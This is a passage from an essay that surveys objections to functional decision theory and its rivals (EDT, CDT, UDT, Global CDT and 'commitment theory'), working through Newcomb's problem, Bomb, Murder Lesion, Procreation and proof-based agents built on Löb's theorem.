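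The same commenter thinks that an account by the philosopher David Chalmers could settle which systems implement which algorithms. Roughly, Chalmers requires that the parts of the physical system correspond to the parts of the computation, and that the system would also have gone through the right steps from other starting states. The US economy almost certainly fails this test for any person's decision algorithm, but so do most predictors. A psychologist who knows the agent well doesn't reproduce the agent's reasoning part by part, and neither does a program that imitates the agent's choices with 99% accuracy. It is hard to see how to loosen the test enough to include these predictors without also including the economy.

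### Similar algorithms

Bentham's Bulldog pressed this point in a June 2026 post. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably doesn't run an exact copy of the agent's algorithm. According to the post, there is no fact about whether the predictor's slightly different algorithm would also have returned "two boxes" if the agent's had. The post makes the same claim about the algorithms of the agent's brother, the next version of the same language model and an almost exact copy, with an exception only for algorithms whose outputs are perfectly correlated.

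An obvious repair, using ordinary probabilities, turns FDT into a version of EDT. The agent compares how much money she would expect if she learned that her algorithm was disposed to one-box with how much she would expect if she learned that it was disposed to two-box. In the lesion case, the same method tells her not to smoke. Counting only what she would learn about other algorithms excludes the lesion, which isn't an algorithm, but the post adds an algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, harms her health and makes her likelier to smoke. Her choice is then evidence about what that algorithm did, so she refrains again. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity that ignores irrelevant resemblances, such as telling the same kind of jokes, and that isn't just how often two algorithms agree.

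One of two good replies from commenters was that computer scientists already compare algorithms. Bubble sort and quicksort order a list by different steps but provably return the same result, and a quicksort that swaps two entries at the end one time in a hundred is clearly close to both.

The other reply concerns a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout a record of her program reaching "cooperate" and translate it into the other language, we get a valid record of her twin's program reaching "cooperate". So she can prove that they will choose alike before she knows what either will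 choose, and she doesn't need a measure of similarity.

This is probably the best answer to the sceptics, but it covers few cases. It works because each step of one program translates into a step of the other, and no such translation connects the agent with her brother. In his case, as with the faulty quicksort, a defender of FDT can only cite how often the two agree, and relying on that correlation leads back to EDT.

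The post also presents a paradox in which someone who has been psychologically identical to the agent until now defects against her. If she defects too, they seem to be running the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so she should have defected. But this is a problem only if their choices help determine whether their algorithms are the same. If that depends instead on which function each computes, then either they compute the same function on the same input, and she will defect too, or they don't, and the paradox doesn't arise.

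### Sudden changes of verdict

MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change abruptly as one gradually turned a mere cause into a predictor. Let S be a physical condition, like the lesion, that tends both to make people one-box and to put money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose S affects the box through a person, who looks for S and adds the money if she finds it. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one-boxing here, which seems arbitrary. But the eye-colour case suggests that Levinstein and Soares would still recommend two-boxing, since the predictor in that case is also a person who checks for a trait.

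Another version of the objection avoids this reply. In it, S itself becomes more complicated in small steps until it amounts to a predictor, and at some step a tiny physical change switches functional decision theory's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Any theory that maximises expected utility changes its advice when one option overtakes another, so a change of verdict isn't a fault in itself. Let d be the agent's probability that the prediction would match whatever her algorithm returned, and suppose that otherwise the prediction would stay as it is. With the standard payoffs, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by $1,000,000 × d − $1,000. This difference grows smoothly with d, and the advice changes at d = 0.001, where the two options are equally good.

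MacAskill's objection is serious only if the prediction depends on the algorithm's output either completely or not at all, and the agent knows which. In that case, a tiny change can raise the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. Allowing intermediate values of d, the probability that the prediction would have matched the agent's choice, would remove this jump. But if there is no fact about whether the prediction would have matched, it is unclear what d measures.

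### Other problems and other people

Schwarz finds the same kind of gap within a single algorithm. If an agent supposes that FDT returns a different act for one decision problem, do FDT's answers to other problems stay the same? Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently. But a claim about what a function returns isn't about any time or place, and Schwarz knows of no good model for supposing such general claims, even when they could be true.

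FDT's advice can depend on the answer. Suppose an agent is choosing between an apple and a pear and slightly prefers the pear. Her neighbour, who also follows FDT, is deciding whether to sell his car. She would gain $100 if he sold it, but FDT in fact recommends that he keep it. If that recommendation stays fixed when she supposes that FDT recommends the apple, she should take the pear. If a version of FDT that recommended the apple would also have recommended selling the car, she should take the apple for the sake of the $100, even though he will keep the car and she won't get the money.

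The input to an FDT agent's algorithm includes her beliefs, aims and observations, and two people hardly ever share all of these. So if we stipulate that the outputs for all other inputs stay fixed, a change in one person's output would hardly ever change another's. But Schwarz's example Procreation links two people's choices. The agent knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children.

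The stipulation would let FDT avoid this problem if the father's beliefs differed at all from the son's, since the father would then have had a different input. But it would also make the agent's choice irrelevant to any prediction based on a simulation that got one detail of her situation wrong. FDT's defenders want the supposition to carry over to some similar inputs but not others, so they need a measure of similarity for inputs as well as for algorithms.

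### Murder Lesion

Levinstein and Soares's treatment of Murder Lesion, a case from James Joyce, shows how they fill such gaps. The agent can shoot at a despot. Killing him is worth 10 to her country, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. Twenty per cent of the population have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. The agent doesn't know whether she has the lesion.

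If she holds the probability of the lesion at its base rate of 20%, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth about −16.7, so an EDT agent doesn't shoot. A CDT agent who treats her own inclinations as evidence wavers until she thinks the lesion is 25% likely, at which point shooting and not shooting are both worth 0.

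Levinstein and Soares point out that one can't get FDT's answer by replacing the act in the CDT agent's graph with the algorithm. The resulting graph would have an arrow from the lesion to the output of a fixed function, which no lesion can change. If the lesion affects what people do, it must do so by a route that bypasses FDT.

They describe one such route, in which everyone has one of two algorithms. One shoots automatically with probability y and otherwise follows FDT, and the other refrains automatically with probability y and otherwise follows FDT. The lesion makes it more or less likely that someone has the first algorithm. Both algorithms ignore FDT equally often, so FDT being in control is no evidence about the lesion, and the probability of having it stays at 20%. Recommending "shoot" therefore adds (1 − y) × 2 = 2 − 2y to the expected payoff, and recommending "refrain" adds 0.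 FDT recommends shooting unless y is 1.

The method is partly working as it should here, because its ban on arrows into a fixed function forces the modeller to say how the lesion operates. But the verdict comes from the assumption that y is the same for both algorithms. Suppose instead that FDT controls 90% of people with the lesion and 50% of those without it. Recommending "shoot" then adds 0.2 × 0.9 × (−30) + 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = −1.4, so FDT recommends refraining.

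If everyone follows FDT when free to do so, Levinstein and Soares's version can match Joyce's figures only if FDT recommends refraining. In that case, his rates of 80% and 10% follow exactly if y = 0.9 and there is an 8 in 9 chance that the lesion produces the first algorithm and the same chance that its absence produces the second. If FDT recommends shooting, no values give these rates, because the two rates must then add up to at least 100%. Levinstein and Soares say that theirs is only one of many ways to fill in the details. The missing details are ordinary facts about how brains work, which someone could in principle discover. This makes Murder Lesion weaker evidence of indeterminacy than the appointment book, where the missing detail may be a logical counterfactual.

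### Can FDT be both silent and wrong?

MacAskill's best-known case against FDT is Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor fails once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note saying the prediction was Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her again.

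MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT's defenders reply that taking Left is the better policy in advance. On the stated odds, that is true unless she would pay more than $100 trillion trillion to avoid such a death. MacAskill thinks the odds no longer matter once she can see the bomb. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring must choose the act with the highest payoff.

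Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT almost never recommends anything, then also uses Bomb to object that it recommends burning to death. The two charges conflict if taken literally, but they can be reconciled because Bomb stipulates a simulation of the agent, the kind of case where FDT's advice is least in doubt. The recommendation to take Left follows from that set-up and Levinstein and Soares's principle that instances of one function vary together. A critic can therefore hold that FDT gives terrible advice when the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent and no advice when the predictor runs something looser. MacAskill also denies that there is a fact about what even a simulation computes, so he can use Bomb only as part of a dilemma, to show what FDT would recommend if there were such a fact.

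Bomb also has a complication that several commenters noticed. An accurate simulation has to receive everything the agent receives, including the note, but the predictor can't know what to write in the note until the simulation has finished. If the simulation received no note, its input was different from the agent's. FDT then recommends Left only if a different output for one input would mean a different output for the other, and whether it would is the question Schwarz raised.

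One can repair the case by having the predictor show the simulation a note. The predictor then leaves a real note and a real bomb only if the simulation takes Right. An agent who would take Left therefore finds the note only if the simulation failed to match her. Her reason for taking Left is that the simulation's output varies with her own, but she can tell from the note that if she takes Left, the two outputs differ.

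## Can a decision theory avoid impossible suppositions?

### Supposing a different agent

FDT runs into impossible suppositions because its agents consider what would happen if one particular function returned something else. Schwarz doesn't see why an agent should consider that, and suggests that she suppose instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this decision problem". That could be true, because some possible agents do choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't think this matters. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an FDT agent stays certain she follows FDT whatever she supposes, and Schwarz complains that they never say why.

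In Newcomb's problem the suggestion seems to give them the answer they want. If the agent were the kind of person who takes both boxes, the predictor would probably have noticed this when studying her and left box B empty. One-boxing is again worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The suggestion also gives a more sensible answer in Procreation, where FDT implies that a man should have children he doesn't want because his father faced the same choice. If he were the kind of person who stays childless, his father would presumably have been no different.

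Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar variant, which they call FDT′. The agent uses her actual decision function, d, to work out how well she would do if she replaced d with each function on a list that doesn't include d. She then acts as the best of those functions would. They argue that this doesn't avoid impossible suppositions, because the predictor predicts the output of d. If the agent imagines that she runs another function, f, while the predictor still models d, the prediction doesn't change with her act, and two-boxing looks $1,000 better. To make the prediction match her act, she has to imagine that everyone who models d gets the answers that f would give, which again means supposing that d returns something it doesn't return.

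This argument works only if the predictor would have modelled d whatever function the agent used. An ordinary predictor models d because the person she studied uses d. If the agent had used f since before the prediction, the predictor would have modelled f instead. So the agent can keep her act and the prediction matched by supposing that she changed before the prediction, without supposing that arithmetic is different.

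The argument does succeed where something else computes d for reasons unrelated to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently arrive at the same decision theory. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an alien who happens to use d. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The alien would have been the same even if she had been a different kind of agent, so she gains $1,000 by defecting whatever it does. Only a supposition about d itself makes the alien's choice vary with hers. Cases like this are much rarer than cases with predictors, and intuitions about them are less firm.

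### "Whatever algorithm I use" and "this very function"

Kocurek develops Schwarz's suggestion by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm returns 'two boxes'". It can mean that whatever algorithm I use returns "two boxes", which is contingent, or that the specific function I actually use does, which is impossible if false. Kocurek thinks the contingent reading is probably enough for FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

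The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies a condition that he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ̂ stand for whatever algorithm the agent uses, which can vary from world to world, and let δ stand for the function she actually uses. P(B ‖ A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A. The condition, slightly simplified, is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ picks a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ picks a) = 1

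She remains certain that she would be using her actual function, both when she supposes that whatever algorithm she uses (δ̂) picks a and when she supposes that this very function (δ) picks a. If she supposes that δ̂ picks a, she is therefore certain that δ does too, and the reverse also holds. Kocurek assumes that when each of two suppositions makes the other certain, both give everything else the same probabilities. On that assumption, the contingent reading doesn't help her.

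People rarely meet the condition, because they can't observe their own thinking well enough to know which function describes it. Kocurek allows exceptions for people who have had years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and for a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is certain she would follow it whatever it recommended. He adds that FDT's proponents developed it for artificial agents, for which the condition may be more reasonable because they may be able to read their own source code.

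Reading one's source code is not enough, though, because Counterfactual Robustness concerns what an agent holds fixed when she supposes something, as well as what she believes. Someone who knows she is wearing her blue coat can still ask what would have happened if she had put on the red one. Likewise, a program that is certain it runs d can ask what would have happened if its programmers had installed f. The program needs some further reason to hold its code fixed, and ordinary predictors don't provide one.

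Kocurek's reading therefore answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in most cases, for the same reason that Schwarz's suggestion does. But it brings FDT very close to CDT. If a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem made an ordinary causal calculation but intervened on the predisposition in her graph instead of on her act, she would get the same figures as FDT and take one box. In the smoking case, the lesion lies upstream of her predisposition, so the same method leaves her risk of cancer unchanged and she smokes. Schwarz complains in his report that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention two earlier proposals that closely resemble theirs, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and one in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. The resemblance is even closer on the contingent reading.

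### Conditioning on the output

An agent who hasn't yet worked out what her function returns could treat its output as an unknown fact. She would ask how much she should expect to get given that it returns "one box", and how much given that it returns "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares mention this "evidential version of FDT" in a footnote and say that some of FDT's supporters hope to define it.

Bentham's Bulldog objects that it would turn FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which again advises against smoking. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the case, smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Of people with the lesion, 99% get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. If the output "smoke" were a sure sign of the lesion and "refrain" a sure sign of its absence, the expected payoffs would be the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000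 for smoking. The agent would therefore refrain, even though refraining does nothing to protect her from cancer.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because the lesion works by making people like smoking. An agent who already knows how much she likes smoking learns little more about the lesion by finding out what her decision function outputs given that liking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT and credit it to Ellery Eells. A predictor, however, has worked out the output itself, which the agent has yet to discover, so that output is still relevant to what is in the box even if she knows her own tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT can use the tickle defence in the smoking case. They call the case "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

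The cases they would rather use against EDT don't count against conditioning on the output. In XOR Blackmail, an updateless agent compares policies before any letter arrives, so she refuses to pay, as an FDT agent does. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very occasionally, a cosmic ray makes her take the option she would otherwise have rejected, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who is almost sure that she will take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign of a ray, so she takes the $1. But the ray interferes after the function has returned its output, so an agent who conditions on the output "$100" has no reason to suspect a ray, and she takes the $100.

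A more serious difficulty arises once the agent has worked out her output, because probabilities conditional on any other output are then undefined. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, may help while she is still unsure. Demski says that it has so far produced only a conditional closer in spirit to EDT's, which agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

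### Scoring policies in advance

Demski's main reply to MacAskill is that UDT, which scores policies by their expected value under the agent's prior, is already well defined for single-player extensive-form games. A game of this kind is a tree of moves and chance events that ends in payoffs. The tree gives every policy an expected payoff, whether or not anyone follows it, and the best policy is the one with the highest. UDT drops only the usual requirement that a policy also be best from each later point in the game.

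MacAskill objects to judging choices by a prior. In his example, he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and found he prefers hummus. Avocado does best by his prior, yet he should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the prior is for ranking policies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado whatever happens".

This is a good reply, and UDT is probably the clearest theory in the family. But someone still has to fit the predictor into the tree. One way is to apply the agent's policy at two points in the tree, once for the predictor's simulation and once for her own act. The calculation is then straightforward, but whoever draws the tree has decided that the simulation follows the agent's policy. That decision plays the same role as the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction in FDT's graph.

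Demski admits that his reply leaves out multi-player games and logical uncertainty. In a multi-player game, the other players choose their own policies, and the tree doesn't show whether a similar player's policy would have changed with the agent's. Under logical uncertainty, the prior has to cover mathematical facts, including what the agent's own program returns, and it becomes unclear what "expected value under the prior" means. UDT is therefore clearest in the cases that least need logical counterfactuals. Demski says that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately chose examples where the expected value is unclear in this way, to focus on the hardest issues.

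### Graphs and proofs

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried to make UDT precise for an agent that is itself a program. In their graphical version, each algorithm has its own node, and the agent sets the node for its own algorithm. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma, the players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Given the right graph, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. But Soares and Fallenstein don't know how a program could construct that graph from a description of the world. It would have to recognise its own algorithm in a foreign programming language, or in code that someone had deliberately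 obscured. They also lack a rule for how a change at one node should affect other algorithms that are only correlated with it.

Their other version replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The environment is a program, E(), which contains the agent's program, A(), and returns an outcome. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each act a, it searches Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) for a proof of "if A() = a, then E() = o". It performs the first act for which it finds one. Against an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. The "if" is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true, so the procedure doesn't require any impossible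 suppositions.

But material conditionals are a poor guide to options that an agent rejects. Suppose a program A() must choose between $5 and $10, and E() is the amount it gets. Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5, then E() = 5, and if A() = 10, then E() = 0". The program looks for a proof of S, takes the $5 if there is one, and takes the $10 otherwise. This rule seems prudent, since S appears to mean that taking the $10 would leave the program with nothing.

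1. If S is provable, the program takes the $5.
2. If the program takes the $5, both halves of S are true. E() is 5, and "if A() = 10, then E() = 0" is true because A() isn't 10.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the program's code, and arithmetic can prove it.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S.
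5. So S is provable, and the program takes the $5.

The program has made no logical error. "If A() = 10, then E() = 0" is true, but only because the program doesn't take the $10, and it doesn't take the $10 because it has proved that conditional.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure avoids this trap when it analyses itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the procedure would not perform some act. Arithmetic would then also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, since a material conditional with a false "if" part is true. The procedure looks for the best outcome first, so it would perform either that act or another that provably leads to the best outcome. If arithmetic is consistent, the procedure can't perform the act ruled out, so it performs the other and actually gets the best outcome. If arithmetic rules out none of its acts, no misleading proofs of this kind arise. In both cases,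 the procedure takes the $10 when it can choose between $5 and $10.

The order of the search protects the procedure from misleading proofs, which rest on the premise that an act won be performed. Such a proof can only be a reason to perform the act, and performing it would make the premise false. The $5 program instead uses the proof as a reason to reject the act, which keeps the premise true. The search order no longer protects the procedure when it evaluates some other program. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always picks the worst of three acts. It provably never picks the middle one, so "if it picks the middle one, the best outcome follows" is provable, and the procedure can wrongly report that the middle act is best.

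The procedure also requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do. And it doesn't cover environments that involve chance, where an agent would need expected utilities given an output that has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm returned something it doesn't in fact return, and how this would affect other algorithms. They say it is not clear that such questions are meaningful.

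### Does CDT suppose impossibilities too?

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with CDT rests on more than determinism. In their view, when a CDT agent considers taking one box, she imagines a different act while holding her decision function fixed. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If the predictor is perfect, she also imagines it making a mistake.

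Schwarz replies, "Who says that?" When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he supposes that her decision function returns "one box". He says that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Pearl's comparatively sketchy theory and ignore more detailed versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms, none of which evaluates ordinary options by supposing anything impossible. The calculator is also a poor comparison, because a calculator that shows 3159 is faulty, which is possible. Demski once argued that CDT must deal with logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematics, but he withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that one can change the state of a physical system and calculate what happens next.

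Still, determinism creates a problem for CDT. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the distant past together entail what the agent will do. She has no causal influence over either, so CDT seems to require her to hold both fixed. But she can't consistently do so while she imagines acting differently. Schwarz set out this problem himself in *Decision-making under determinism* (2014).

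Arif Ahmed gave a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT). A scientist is almost certain that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She must endorse or deny L in print, and she only wants to be right. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the closest worlds where she acts differently share our past until a small miracle just before the act. So if L is true and she endorses it, L is false in the closest worlds where she denies it, and her denial would be right too. A similar argument covers the case where she actually denies L. Whenever endorsing L would be right, then, denying it would also be right, and CDT permits her to deny a theory she is almost sure is true.

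Some defenders of CDT respond by adding impossible worlds. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy L. Williamson (not the defender of vacuism) and Sandgren (2021) consider worlds with our laws and our past where the agent acts differently. Endorsing L then wins exactly when L is true. They reject Nolan's condition that every possible world is closer than any impossible one, and they require the closest worlds to contain as few further impossibilities as they can. They also offer a solution without impossible worlds, in which the scientist bets on whether L is true in the actual world, a fact that stays the same whatever she supposes.

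Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, proposes a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. On this account, a counterfactual is true if changing the variable for its "if" part in a correct causal model yields its "then" part. Suppose a coin has landed heads and the agent didn't bet. A model with the equation "win = bet × heads" has the values bet = 0 and heads = 1. Changing bet to 1 makes win equal to 1, so she would have won if she had bet. The model contains no variables for the Big Bang or the laws of physics, so this calculation doesn't produce a contradiction.

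Schwarz worries that repairs of this kind use outcomes that are either incomplete or inconsistent. If an outcome combines the supposed laws and past with a different act, it is contradictory, and it is unclear how to value it. This is close to his complaint about FDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison is fairer than he suggests in his referee report. However, an FDT agent who makes suppositions about a fixed function faces the problem in every decision, while a CDT agent faces it only when her payoff depends on the laws or the distant past. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a CDT agent can suppose a small miracle in her own brain, which leaves the contents of the boxes as they are.

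### Judging characters and keeping commitments

If FDT's contingent reading is really a causal calculation about predispositions, one could apply CDT separately to predispositions and to acts. MacAskill proposes this and calls it Global CDT. It evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by the expected utility they would cause. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Having a cooperative character benefits the agent if she will play repeatedly, or if other people can tell what she is like. Characters are contingent and have ordinary effects, so the calculation doesn't require supposing anything impossible.

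Global CDT doesn't give an agent already facing the boxes the single answer that FDT promises. It would have been best for her to have a one-boxing character before the prediction, but the right act now is to take both boxes. Demski replies that one of the things to evaluate could be "the output of the algorithm given these inputs", and that Global CDT would then agree with FDT. But adding the output would bring back the question of what a different output would change, and MacAskill has no reason to add it.

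In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), Schmied suggested that FDT and its relatives are theories of commitment, not of rational choice. (LessWrong is an online forum where many of FDT's supporters write.) Most people agree that someone who could bind herself in advance to refuse a blackmailer should do so. Schmied recommends one general commitment, made as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In Bomb, an agent who has made this commitment takes Left and burns to death, because taking Left was the better policy in advance. Schmied says that the commitment matches FDT's recommendations without requiring us to call burning to death rational.

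He thinks his proposal also covers a case that Global CDT misses. A predictor asks the agent for money because some digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have paid her a larger sum, but only if he expected her to pay when it was odd. Once she knows the digit, no character she might have had could have earned her the larger sum, because the digit could not have been even. An agent who keeps the commitment she would have made before she knew the digit pays. But to work out that commitment, she needs prior probabilities for mathematical facts, which is part of what Demski's defence of UDT leaves out.

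Schmied's proposal gives up the claim that FDT describes what it is rational to do, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defend. It also doesn't solve the problem of counterfactuals, as he acknowledges. An agent deciding what to commit to still has to know how a similar but not identical agent would respond. She can use CDT to work this out if the other agent will observe her commitment or predict her after she makes it. If the prediction came first, her commitment can't have caused it, and she has to rely either on EDT, which Schmied thinks probably works here, or on logical counterfactuals.
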